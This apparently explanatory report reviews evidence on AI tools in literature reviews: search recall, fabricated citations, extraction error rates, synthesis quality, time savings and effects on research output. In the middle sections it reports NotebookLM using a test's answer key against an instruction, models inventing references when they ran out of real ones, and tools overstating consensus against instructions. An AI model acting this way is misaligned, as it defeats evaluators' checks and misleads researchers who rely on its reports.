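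The researchers also asked ChatGPT for as many studies as four published systematic reviews had included, 59 in all. It found 25 of the reviews' studies, or 42%. The specialists rated 42 of the reviews' studies and 36 of ChatGPT's as highly relevant, and 24 of these were in both. By this measure, ChatGPT came closer to the human reviewers, and each found highly relevant studies that the other had missed. Di Febo and colleagues used the free version and ran each prompt once.

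### Paywalls and blocked websites

A tool can also miss papers that it cannot open. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the term "Spanish plume", which originally meant a layer of warm, dry air that flows over moist air and is associated with severe storms in western Europe. Schultz had led a review that identified 102 articles containing the phrase. In July and August 2026, the researchers asked five AI tools to find as many such articles as they could. Two of them, Codex and Claude Code, are coding agents that can control a browser on the user's computer, so the researchers could also run them with a university library login.

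| Tool | Articles found, out of 102 | With a library login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | Not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 | Not tested |
| Claude Code | 15 | 79 |
| Claude's research mode | 7 | Not tested |

This was a hard test, because 84 of the articles mention the Spanish plume only in passing, and a search of titles and abstracts would miss most of those. A researcher would care more about the other 18, which discuss it properly. Used without a login, the tools found between 4 and 12 of these, so even the best missed a third.

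The login helped so much partly because it got the agents past websites that had blocked them. Without it, Claude Code found none of the 11 articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals. These are free to read a year after publication, but the society's website blocked Claude Code's automated requests. Codex could access the site and found eight of the articles.

Together, the tools found 78% of the articles published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. Anyone with a library login can fix this fairly easily if their tool can use it.

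### Fabricated citations

Language models that answer from memory often invent their references. Asai and colleagues found that when GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, had no search tool, between 78% and 90% of the papers it cited did not exist. The rest of the answer can still be correct. UBC Wiki's *Artificial intelligence (AI) Search Tools Used in Literature Reviews and Comprehensive Searching*, a librarian's annotated list of studies, summarises the comparison with librarians by Blasingame and colleagues. GPT-4 answered 83% of 216 clinical questions correctly, but the researchers could confirm only 60 of its 162 references as real.

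Searching has nearly eliminated fabricated references, at least in short lists. Di Febo and colleagues checked every reference from their five tools and found no fabricated ones when they asked for about ten papers at a time. When they asked ChatGPT-5 for longer lists, ten of its 59 references were fabricated. All ten came after the 11th reference in a list, and nine were on a single new topic for which the researchers had requested 22 studies. They suggest that the model started inventing papers when it ran out of real ones. Asking for 20 experiments on removing signs of a test would therefore be risky, since there may be only six.

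In the Spanish plume test, the five tools named only real articles, and the reviews that AI tools later wrote cited only real ones. Two of the search reports attached the wrong title to a real article. The researchers excluded a sixth search, by Google's NotebookLM, because it had used the answer key despite an instruction not to. That search listed one article that does not exist, with the DOI of an unrelated paper.

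Results for news articles are much worse. Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines in 2025, and *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that they cited the wrong source 60% of the time. News stories have no equivalent of a DOI, and many websites republish them, so this result is probably weak evidence about journal articles. It may be more relevant to grey literature such as blog posts.

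### Real papers, wrong claims

Al Kalbani and colleagues describe a 2025 test by Wu and colleagues, who compared answers from seven language models with the medical sources they cited. Between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its statements lacked support. A long answer can easily fail this test because it takes only one unsupported statement. If errors are independent, an answer with ten statements has a 60% chance of being fully supported when 5% of statements lack support, and a 3% chance when 30% do.

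Newer tools quote their sources accurately but don't necessarily understand them. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM all 102 articles and asked each tool to fill in a table with one row per article, including a quotation. Every quotation from Codex and Claude Code was word for word. NotebookLM altered seven of its 101 quotations and gave the wrong page for more than half of the others.

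The tools were much worse at judging what an article was about. All three recognised the 18 articles that discuss the Spanish plume in depth. But Codex and NotebookLM also classed more than three quarters of the 84 passing mentions as in-depth discussions, and Claude Code did so with 40% of them. With the test prompts, a tool that made this mistake might list 40 papers "on" removing signs of a test when most contain one sentence about it. The researcher might then conclude that the topic is crowded and drop a good idea.

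Some of these cases are debatable, since deciding whether a mention is "passing" takes judgement, and the researchers counted every disagreement with their own earlier classification as an error. Mistakes about more concrete facts are harder to excuse. For instance, the tools had to record whether each article described a prefrontal trough, a feature of the weather ahead of a cold front. The earlier review had found descriptions of troughs in seven articles. NotebookLM correctly identified six of them, but also reported a trough in 33 other articles.

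### How often do people make mistakes?

People also make many mistakes. *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019) had 26 pairs of people extract data from published studies. After both members of a pair extracted the data separately and settled their differences, 15% of the items were still wrong, compared with 16% when one person extracted the data and the other checked it. Missing items counted as errors, according to *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, an early report of the trial by Saldanha, Smith and colleagues. For a study with the median number of items, 121, an error rate of 15% means about 18 errors.

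Most such errors are small. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared data extraction by people alone with extraction by Claude checked by a person, using 9,341 data items from work on six real systematic reviews. People working alone got 11.0% of the items wrong, but only 2.7% were major errors. With Claude and a human checker, the figures were 9.0% and 2.5%. The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The study used versions of Claude that are now well out of date.

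Results vary widely across tests of AI data extraction. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* found that Elicit and ChatGPT scored between 88.8% and 92.2% on precision, recall and F1, but invented 4% of the data. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, found an average accuracy of 73%.

| Who extracted the data | Items wrong, incomplete or missing | Source |
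|---|---|---|
| Two people separately, then settling differences | 15% | The 2019 trial |
| One person, with another checking | 16% | The 2019 trial |
| People only | 11.0% | Gartlehner and colleagues |
| Claude, with a person checking | 9.0% | Gartlehner and colleagues |
| AI, on health economics studies | 27% | The case study in health economics |
| Elicit, on methods, participants and treatments | 4.4% | Tang and colleagues |

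The kind of data explains some of this range. Elicit's 4.4% is for descriptions of how a study worked, which are usually easy to find in the text. In the health economics study, the AI got 25% of the cost figures wrong but only 9% of patients' characteristics, though it often left those characteristics out. The rates also depend on whether errors are counted per study or per data item. *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024), a trial with 100 postgraduate students, reports error rates of 60% to 65% per study, which fell to between 40% and 45% after double-checking. These rates are not directly comparable with the 15% figure, because a study with many data items has many chances to contain an error. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) reports human error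 rates of up to 50% in earlier research.

So an AI research assistant with a 10% error rate may be no worse than the people it replaces. But its errors may do more damage if they are all in the same direction, because some of people's random errors cancel out when a review combines many studies. NotebookLM's 33 extra troughs would instead make an occasional feature of Spanish plumes seem common.

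### Can they write a good synthesis?

The most encouraging evidence comes from OpenScholar. Asai and colleagues had experts in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience write 108 research questions and answer them with citations, which took about an hour per question. Other experts then compared these answers with AI-written ones. They preferred OpenScholar's answer to the expert's 51% of the time when it used its own small model and 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o, but preferred the answer from GPT-4o alone only 32% of the time. OpenScholar's searching and revising must account for the improvement over GPT-4o alone, since the model was the same. Asai and colleagues also found OpenScholar's citations about as accurate as the experts'.

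The experts who preferred OpenScholar's answers mainly liked how much they covered. But its answers were about twice as long as the human ones, or longer, and a person who had spent another hour writing might have covered as much.

Al Kalbani and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in the Spanish plume test. Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM each wrote a synthesis of the 102 articles, organised around ten themes such as where the air comes from and what researchers still disagree about. Two specialists in severe storms rated each synthesis theme by theme, from 1 to 5 on five criteria, without knowing which tool had written it. Reviewer A had led the original review, and Reviewer B had not been involved in it.

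| Average rating out of 5 | Accuracy (A) | Insight (A) | Accuracy (B) | Insight (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Both reviewers rated every synthesis higher for accuracy than for insight. Reviewer B called one "just a summary without any insights". Reviewer A had a much higher opinion of Claude Code's synthesis, which cited 79 of the articles, including all 18 important ones.

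All three tools overstated how much researchers agree, despite an instruction in the prompt not to claim a consensus unless the articles demonstrated one. NotebookLM's answer described an "absolute consensus". It also attributed a sentence from a referee's comments on a manuscript to the published article.

One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer, but the original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several of the 102 articles make the same mistake, so the tool had not invented it, and checking the claim against one of those articles would have seemed to confirm it. Only someone who knew the 1968 paper that first described the plume, or who noticed that the articles contradicted each other, would have caught the error.

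The two tests look contradictory, but they set very different standards.

| | OpenScholar's comparison | Spanish plume test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer one question | Synthesise 102 articles in 3,600 to 7,500 words |
| Human work | Answers that took about an hour each | A published review by specialists |
| Judges | Experts choosing the better answer | Two specialists rating ten themes, one of whom also checked quotations |
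| Models | From 2024 | From summer 2026 |

An AI tool could easily beat an expert's hour of work and still fall short of a review that specialists spent far longer on. Choosing between two answers also rewards visible strengths, such as clear organisation and wide coverage. An expert comparing answers may not open the cited papers, and would then be unlikely to notice a quotation from the wrong document. If Asai and colleagues' experts had checked every claim against the literature, they might have found more errors in OpenScholar's answers, the human ones, or both.

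The Spanish plume test has the opposite weakness, because the reviewers didn't rate any human-written synthesis alongside the AI ones. We therefore can't tell whether 2.4 out of 5 for insight is low for this task. Reviewer B might have given a good PhD student the same score. The two reviewers gave the same rating only 24% of the time, and Reviewer A's scores were almost a point higher on average. Al Kalbani and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may also have limited the tools, because it had many rules against unsupported statements and didn't ask for interpretation.

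The tools' suggestions for future research showed some insight. Codex and Claude Code proposed calculating where the air in many plumes had come from, and Codex also suggested studying plumes that produced no storms. The original review had made similar recommendations. The tools had no access to that review during the test, but it had been public for more than a year, so the models may have learned from it in training.

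In a fairer test, a few specialists would write their own syntheses of the same articles. Reviewers who didn't know which syntheses were AI-written could then rate them all and check a random sample of claims. This would show whether people also overstate agreement, which seems quite likely.

Earlier models drew the same complaint about insight. In *LLMs for Academic Workflows*, Chaudhry, Hao and Alwahaby (2026) rated 20 reviews on AI in education that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, had written from lists of papers. The reviews scored 52 to 61 out of 75, but many described one study after another without connecting them, and some left out leading researchers. Omitting important work is less of a problem when a newer tool already has the papers. In the Spanish plume test, all three tools cited the four articles that Schultz's review had classed as essential, but they still tended to summarise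 more than they explained.

The tool's choice of papers can change the conclusions. *Writing literature reviews with AI* compared two reviews that the same language model wrote about making food systems sustainable. Both drew on a set of 280 papers, but the model selected the papers for one review and the researchers selected them for the other. The selections overlapped by only 20%. The model's selection led to a mainstream, politically neutral review. The researchers' selection had more work from outside the dominant Western research community and led to a critical review concerned with power. Nobody had asked for either slant, and checking every citation in one review would not show a reader how different the other was.

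## How much time do AI tools save on a literature review?

Published estimates suggest that AI tools make a literature review between 1.3 times as fast (23% less time) and 19 times as fast. The estimates differ mostly because the low ones include the hours people spend checking and rewriting what a tool produces, while the highest include only the hours the tool runs.

### One review done twice

The 23% figure comes from an experiment that the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, ran with two government departments in early 2024. Two of its junior researchers each wrote a rapid review of how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. They had similar experience, received the same instructions and worked separately. One used no AI, and the other used ChatGPT 4, Claude 2 and the free versions of two search tools, Elicit and Consensus. *AI-Assisted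 vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports the hours each researcher recorded.

| Phase | Without AI (hours) | With AI (hours) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for papers | 23 | 16 | −7 |
| Selecting papers | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 | −19 |
| Synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 | −14 |
| **First draft** | **99.5** | **63.5** | **−36** |
| Revisions | 18.25 | 27 | +8.75 |
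| **Total** | **117.75** | **90.5** | **−27.25** |

The first draft took 36% less time with AI. Nearly all of the saving came from reading and writing, since finding and choosing the papers took 30 hours with AI and 33 without. The researcher with AI spent four hours trying out search tools. They also looked at each paper less closely during the search, and then took longer to select papers.

Revising the AI-assisted draft took 8.75 hours longer than revising the draft written without AI, which used up about a quarter of the 36 hours saved. Senior staff found the AI-assisted draft stilted and repetitive, and one compared it to an "undergrad essay". It tended to present each finding in isolation, while the researcher without AI had explained how the studies fitted together. That researcher had probably worked out the connections during the 34 hours of analysis. If so, some of the time that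 AI saved on analysis was later spent on revision.

However, the senior staff knew which draft was AI-assisted, and several were more suspicious of it, so they may have asked for more changes to it. The totals also leave out the time these staff spent reading and commenting.

It is hard to tell whether the two reviews were equally good. They drew on 38 papers between them, and only four appeared in both. Egan and colleagues judged both lists credible and thought the lists would have overlapped much more if the search had lasted several months instead of two weeks. When they put the same question to Elicit and Google Scholar, the first pages of results also had no papers in common.

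The main limitation is that the experiment compared only two researchers, who could easily have differed by 27 hours on a review of this size even if neither had used AI. The tools are also long out of date, and the researcher using them had to combine four products to finish the review. The experiment shows how the time was spent, but the 23% is a poor forecast of what a current tool would save.

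### Twenty hours against 385

The highest estimate comes from *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026), by researchers at Oxford, Imperial College London and elsewhere. They built AgentSLR, a workflow that searches for papers about an infectious disease, screens them, and extracts data such as the death rate and the time between infections. They compared it with a group of epidemiologists who had reviewed the same diseases by hand. The table shows averages for Ebola, Lassa fever, SARS and Zika.

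| Stage | Papers | AgentSLR (hours) | People, estimated (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching papers | 9,132 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Screening titles and abstracts | 9,132 | 1.6 | 114.2 |
| Converting PDFs to text | 9,132 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Screening full texts | 1,102 | 0.6 | 73.5 |
| Extracting data | 395 | 13.4 | 197.5 |
| **Total** | | **20.0** | **385.1** |

Measured in hours of work, AgentSLR is 19.3 times as fast as a person. The paper also reports a 58-fold reduction in calendar days, but the extra factor of three is only because AgentSLR runs 24 hours a day while a person works eight.

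The researchers estimated the 385 hours by asking a research associate in the epidemiology group how long each step took, then multiplying the answers by the number of papers. The associate's estimates were 30 to 60 seconds for an abstract, two to six minutes for a full text, and typically half an hour for data extraction. Using the low end of both screening ranges gives a total of about 310 hours, and using the high end gives about 460, so the speed-up could be anywhere from 15 to 23 times on these answers alone. People might take even longer, because the calculation leaves out the time needed to fetch papers and counts each abstract once, although many reviews have two people screen everything.

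The bigger problem is that AgentSLR's 20 hours don't include the time an expert would need to check the results. The researchers tested five language models, and none had an average F1 score above 0.67 for data extraction. The one they used for the timings, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.64. Six epidemiologists also rated its work from 1 to 7, where 4 meant they could use it with moderate supervision. They gave it 4.2 for extracting facts about a disease, but only 2.8 for describing the mathematical models that papers used. Stronger language models have come out since, so a new test might well go better.

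By a rough calculation, human supervision could make a review with AgentSLR only 1.7 times as fast as one done by hand, instead of 19 times. When AgentSLR did all the screening, it kept 81% of the papers that the epidemiologists had included. This rose to 92% when people screened the abstracts and AgentSLR screened only the full texts, which is the arrangement the paper favours. But having people screen the abstracts adds 114 hours. If checking and correcting the extracted data then takes 15 minutes per paper, half as long as extracting it by hand, that adds another 99 hours and brings the total to about 231. The 15 minutes is a guess, but any plausible figure would greatly reduce the speed-up.

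### How much of the time is checking?

Two studies of data extraction timed the AI both with and without a person checking its work. In *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, Kasireddy, Chow and colleagues tested a system on 20 papers about cancer treatments. It took 4.5 minutes per paper by itself and 64.5 minutes with human verification, compared with about 240 minutes for a person working by hand. The system was therefore 53 times as fast as a person, or 3.7 times as fast when the checking time is included.

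*Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports a similar pattern. ChatGPT took 26.6 seconds to extract the data from each study. With human review, each study took just under 14 minutes, 22 minutes less than extraction by hand. ChatGPT alone was about 80 times as fast as extraction by hand, but only about 2.6 times as fast when human review was included.

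In both studies, people's time made up more than nine tenths of the total once checking was included. A faster model would therefore save very little time. If Kasireddy and colleagues' system had worked instantly, each paper would still have taken an hour.

Other experiments timed people working with and without AI, so their results include any time the participants spent checking. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026), five reviewers at a Japanese infectious disease centre completed 20 tasks on papers about mpox. A computer assigned each task to be done with or without a summary by OpenAI's o3 model. After adjusting for differences between people and papers, the researchers estimated that the summaries saved 7.9 minutes, or about 23%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.5 minutes to a saving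 of 17.3 minutes, so the trial was too small to show whether the summaries saved any time.

This trial may also understate what AI can do. The reviewers still had to assess each paper and propose a clinical action without AI, so the summary could speed up only part of the task. The model also received only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, which is probably less than half the length of an average paper.

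*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* tested LEADS, a language model built for medical papers, with two medical researchers who each did 360 short extraction tasks. They took 27% less time on the tasks where they could see LEADS's answer, and their accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.85. They said the answers needed checking but helped them find the right place in the paper. LEADS can therefore save time by speeding up the researchers' own work, even when a fair number of its answers are wrong.

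A larger experiment used clinical trial protocols rather than published studies. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 research coordinators each filled in one spreadsheet from scratch and corrected another that AI had already filled in. With AI, the median time per protocol was 60 minutes (40%) shorter, and the average time was 47 minutes (about 28%) shorter.

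| Study | Task | By hand | With AI and human checking | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishikane and colleagues | Summarise and assess a paper | 34.5 minutes | 27.5 minutes | 1.3 |
| The LEADS study | One short extraction | 113.9 seconds | 83.3 seconds | 1.4 |
| The protocol study | Extract data from a trial protocol | 150 minutes | 90 minutes | 1.7 |
| The customised ChatGPT study | Extract data from a study | About 36 minutes | Just under 14 minutes | 2.6 |
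| Kasireddy and colleagues | Extract data from a cancer paper | About 240 minutes | 64.5 minutes | 3.7 |

With checking included, the speed-ups range from about 1.3x to 3.7x. The size of the task may explain some of the remaining variation. Kasireddy and colleagues collected 106 variables, often with many values each, and copying those by hand takes far longer than confirming them. On a short task, an AI tool saves less time because the person has to open the paper anyway.

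Gartlehner and colleagues' comparison of Claude and human extraction in six real reviews also measured time. An earlier version, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, reports a median saving of 41 minutes per study when a person checked Claude's work. If the average was similar, the total saving was about 43 hours across the 63 studies. But Gartlehner and colleagues say they had trouble tracking time consistently. Reviewers on a real project get interrupted, switch between tasks and forget to stop the clock, so timings can be less reliable in a more realistic setting.

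### Surveys, pilots and vendors

Few studies have measured how much time AI tools save, despite the number of tools available. For *How Much Time Does Artificial Intelligence Really Save in Evidence Synthesis?*, Bobrowska, Murton and colleagues searched in June 2025 for studies of AI in literature reviews and found 56 that reported savings in time or workload. They presented the results that November at a conference of ISPOR, a society for health economics research. The median time saved was 60%, which makes the work 2.5 times as fast, but this came from only eight data points. Forty-five of the studies reported savings on selecting papers from titles and abstracts, and only two reported savings on data extraction.

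They also calculated a median saving of 0.017 hours per study, or about one minute. Most of the results concern screening, where saving a minute on each of 10,000 abstracts would add up to more than four weeks' work. A researcher who reads 30 abstracts to check an idea would save half an hour.

Bobrowska and colleagues had more data on workload, which fell by a median of 65% across 25 data points. Workload in screening usually means the number of papers people have to go through, which can fall by much more than the time they spend. Suppose 650 of 1,000 abstracts are obviously irrelevant and take ten seconds each, while the other 350 take a minute each. A tool that removes the 650 cuts the workload by 65% but saves only 24% of the time.

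Companies that sell these tools often advertise reductions in workload. Nested Knowledge cites an evaluation by another company, Certara, in which its software cut workload in key steps by 85% on average and saved about 80% of the time on screening. If the 85% referred to time, those steps would be nearly seven times as fast. Elicit addresses the time spent checking more directly by linking each extracted fact to its source, so that "verification doesn't offset time savings". The links save people from searching the paper, but they still have to read the passage and decide whether it supports the answer.

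A buyer's test found smaller savings. Pandey, Sood and colleagues, most of whom work for the drug company AstraZeneca, compared ten commercial platforms with three reviews done by people in *EVALUATING AI-ASSISTED LITERATURE REVIEW PLATFORMS AT TASK-LEVEL AGAINST HUMAN-LED BASELINES*. An initial evaluation in 2026 found time savings of 33% to 47%, and people still had to remove the many irrelevant papers that the platforms let through. The baseline was two people reviewing every paper, so replacing one of them with software would save nearly half of the human time even if the other worked no faster. A platform can also save time by discarding relevant papers. In abstract screening, the share of relevant papers that platforms kept ranged from 46% to 100%.

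Users' opinions of AI tools are more mixed than the advertising suggests. K4DD, a programme that answers research questions for the UK Foreign Office, tried AI tools on 19 reports between October 2024 and April 2025. Avis, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools*, collected the views of the ten researchers but did not record hours. Of the researchers' comments on speed, 44% were positive, 50% mixed and 6% negative. They rated the tools as "ideal" for four of the 19 reports and "superficial" for 11. Avis and colleagues concluded that the overall impact was not transformative.

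The pilot's rules probably explain some of this. For legal and ethical reasons, K4DD did not let its researchers upload documents to the tools or use AI to write report text. The Behavioural Insights Team's researcher did both, and saved 33 hours on analysis and synthesis. K4DD's researchers mostly used the tools to get to know a topic and clarify the question. Most of their reports take only six days, so there was less time to save. Their rating of the tools' speed did rise from 3.5 out of 5 in the first poll to 4 in the last.

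### Cochrane's CESAR study

Tools change faster than researchers can test them, which is a practical problem for all of these studies. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of people who write reviews and guidelines, in which 89% had used an automation tool and most reported saving time, but they often stopped using the tools. The biggest barrier was not knowing how well a tool performed.

The CESAR project tests tools continuously to try to keep its answers up to date. It belongs to Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews in medicine. Cochrane plans to run it on about 15 updates of its own reviews. The protocol, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, covers abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. The project measures time on each task, accuracy, usability and whether a tool gives the same answer twice.

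The design comes from drug trials, where researchers used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to test several treatments at once:

1. People do each task in the usual way and serve as the control group for every tool.
2. The first two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, do the same kinds of task.
3. At an interim analysis, the researchers compare each tool's results with minimum standards that they set in advance.
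4. They can drop a tool that falls short and add another, perhaps one of five on a reserve list, without restarting the study.

Sharing a control group saves a lot of work, because testing seven tools in separate studies would require seven groups of people to do the reviewing by hand. But the researchers will have to take care with tools that are added late, because these may work on different reviews from the earlier ones. A new tool could appear faster than people only because its papers were shorter.

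Reviewers have not agreed on how good a tool needs to be, so the researchers also had to set thresholds, which they based partly on a survey of what reviewers expect. CESAR will look at whether the tools' mistakes change a review's conclusions, which Cochrane says nobody has yet quantified. If most mistakes do not, reviewers could reasonably do less checking and save more time.

Cochrane aimed for interim analyses in mid-2026 and results towards the end of the year. No results appear to have come out by early December.

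### When does a tool break even?

A tool saves time only if

running + checking + correcting < doing the task by hand

where everything is in hours of somebody's time. If the tool runs while its user gets on with something else, the running time matters only to someone waiting for the answer.

In Kasireddy and colleagues' study, running the tool took 4.5 minutes per paper, checking and correcting its output took 60 minutes, and doing the work by hand took 240 minutes. The tool therefore saved 175.5 minutes per paper. Checking and correcting would have had to take almost four times as long to eliminate the saving.

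But these per-paper figures leave out setup, which can also take time. Kasireddy and colleagues first refined their system on seven other papers. Suppose this took 40 hours. At 175.5 minutes saved per paper, the team would need to process 14 papers to save that much time. The 20 papers in the test would take 80 hours by hand and 61.5 hours with AI, including setup. That 23% saving is the same as in the Behavioural Insights Team's experiment. For 500 papers, the saving would be 71%. Someone with a small review may therefore do better with a ready-made tool that is less accurate but needs no setup.

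People can make a tool look faster by checking less. If the team had checked only one fact in five, each paper might have taken 16.5 minutes, or about a fifteenth of the time it takes by hand, but they would have missed about four fifths of the errors.

The time it takes to check an assistant's answer also depends on the answer. Suppose the AI safety researcher with the test prompts asks an assistant whether anyone has already run the experiment. If the assistant finds a paper that describes it, the researcher can open the paper and confirm this in a few minutes. If the assistant reports that nobody has run it, the researcher can check only by searching again by other means, which may take as long as a search by hand. The assistant therefore saves the most time on this question when it finds such a paper.

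### Do people actually check?

Some people check AI output carefully and others hardly at all. Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025), in *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, interviewed eight researchers who use AI in their writing. One said of the AI's output, "I wish I could trust it, but I can't." Interviewees described copying titles from ChatGPT into Google Scholar to see whether the papers existed, and comparing summaries with the original PDFs. Several used one tool to find papers, another to check them and a third to help with the writing.

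The researchers also had to recheck text they had already verified, because asking AI to improve a paragraph could move a citation to a different claim or slightly change the meaning of a sentence. This checking could recur with every edit, and studies that time a single extraction do not measure it. Eight interviews are too few to show how common the problem is, and tools with better citations may have reduced it since.

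Others seem content to check less. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, asked 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, to try a review system called CoSLR for about 15 minutes. The system stops at several points until the user approves its work, but 35% of participants still rated their trust in its summaries without further human checking at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants with more of this trust also tended to expect larger time savings, although the correlation was weak (0.30, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

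Islam and colleagues did not measure how long the work took or whether anyone skipped the checks. People who like a new system may rate everything about it highly. But the pattern is a reason to be careful with surveys of time saved, because some of the people who report the largest savings may check the least.

Skipping the check can lose more time than it saves, even when the risk is small. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an assistant wrongly reports that nobody has run the experiment, and that the mistake would waste three months of the researcher's time, or about 500 hours. The expected loss is 25 hours. A ten-hour check that catches half of such mistakes would save 12.5 hours on average, slightly more than the time it takes.

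## Does faster literature work lead to more or better research?

A researcher who saves 30 hours on a literature review still has to design the experiment, run it and write it up. How much sooner the project finishes depends on how much of it was literature work to begin with:

project speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of project time that literature work used to take, and s is the task speed-up. Suppose a project takes 100 days and p is 0.2, so the researcher spends 20 days on the literature and 80 on everything else.

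| Task speed-up (s) | Days on literature | Days for the whole project | Project speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 15.4 | 95.4 | 1.05 |
| 3.7 | 5.4 | 85.4 | 1.17 |
| 19.3 | 1.0 | 81.0 | 1.23 |
| Instant | 0 | 80 | 1.25 |

A literature tool cannot make the whole project more than 1.25 times faster, because the other 80 days of work remain. Published estimates of how much AI tools speed up literature work range from 1.3 to 19.3 times, and the highest that included the time people spent checking is 3.7. Going from 3.7 to 19.3 saves only about four more days.

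The 0.2 is an assumption. In 2012, American scientists estimated that they spent about 7% of their working time reading, not counting time spent searching. The share of time spent on literature work rises when other work gets faster. If AI coding tools cut the 80 days to 40, the 20 days of literature work become a third of the project, and a literature tool could then speed up the project by at most a further factor of 1.5.

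### If researchers read more instead of finishing sooner

The formula assumes that the researcher does the same amount of literature work as before. In practice, someone who can search faster may search more, and the extra searching may be worth something. Kwa's model of coding at Anthropic allows for this. It includes a number σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. Applied to literature work, it gives

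gain in research output = (p × s^(σ − 1) + 1 − p)^(1 / (σ − 1))

When σ is 0, every project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work, and this expression becomes the formula above. When σ is 1, it becomes s^p, which has no upper limit. The table again uses p = 0.2.

| | s = 1.3 | s = 3.7 | s = 19.3 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.22 | 1.40 | 1.56 |
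| σ = 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.81 | None |

The value of σ hardly matters with a slow tool but matters a great deal with a very fast one. With the very fast tool and a σ of 1, the researcher still spends a fifth of the time on the literature but gets through 19.3 times as much of it. That could help a theorist who works by combining other people's results, but it would do little for a biologist waiting for cells to grow.

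Kwa argues that σ is probably at least 0.5 for coding, since Anthropic's staff could hardly have produced eight times as much code if the rest of their work had strictly limited them. Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for literature work. Kwa also warns that people produce a lot of "barely useful" code when code is easy to produce. At METR, for example, people have redone a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check.

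Both versions of the formula also assume that speeding up one task doesn't change the others. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tested a similar assumption with records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools earlier with those that adopted them later. The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' output did not rise to match. With AI agents, colleagues took longer to review code, left more comments and sent more of it back. A literature assistant could have the same effect if it gives a researcher 60 plausible papers where a slower search would have produced 20.

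### Duplicates, better questions and new questions

The formula leaves out some of the best reasons to search the literature, such as to avoid repeating work by accident. Suppose each of ten projects takes 60 days, including 12 on the literature. A tool with a task speed-up of 1.3 saves 2.8 days per project, or 28 days in total. If it also shows the researcher that somebody has already done one of the ten experiments, it saves the 48 days that the rest of that project would have taken.

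This second saving comes from finding more of the relevant papers rather than finding them faster, so a slow librarian who found the same paper would be just as useful. There is no saving if the researcher would have found the paper anyway. The saving is also smaller if the experiment was worth repeating, as it may be when the first one was small or badly run.

Faster literature work does help people choose a question. If it takes two days to check whether an idea is new, most people will check only their favourite. If it takes ten minutes, they can check ten ideas in an afternoon and pick the most promising. The chosen project may take as long as the one it replaced, so its speed-up would be 1 (no time saved), even if the result is worth far more.

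In *Research with AI Agents*, Lotz and Wenzel (2026) describe using an AI system to search for papers, summarise them, and then look for evidence for and against each section of their article. They believe they could not otherwise have surveyed such a broad field in the time they had. The system made occasional mistakes, including one-sided assessments of papers. They write that getting 10 to 50 references in ten minutes saves someone the preselection but not the reading, and they still read every work they cited.

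They also worry that delegation could make people worse at choosing questions, and cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who warns of a "flattening of the difficulty profile" of a field. A researcher who hands every question to an AI may lose the feel for which ones are hard and which would matter most. If so, the hours of reading that a tool removes were partly training, and without them people would choose worse projects years later.

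Finally, faster answers let people settle questions they would otherwise have dropped, as Ottawa's doctors did with the librarians' help. In a calculation of time saved, the time spent on these extra answers appears as a loss, because dropping the questions would have taken no time. How often researchers drop a question because the reading would take too long is unknown.

### What scientists do with AI

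Three AI companies published studies of scientists' use of AI in the autumn of 2026. The companies have data that nobody else has, but they also clearly stand to benefit from favorable results.

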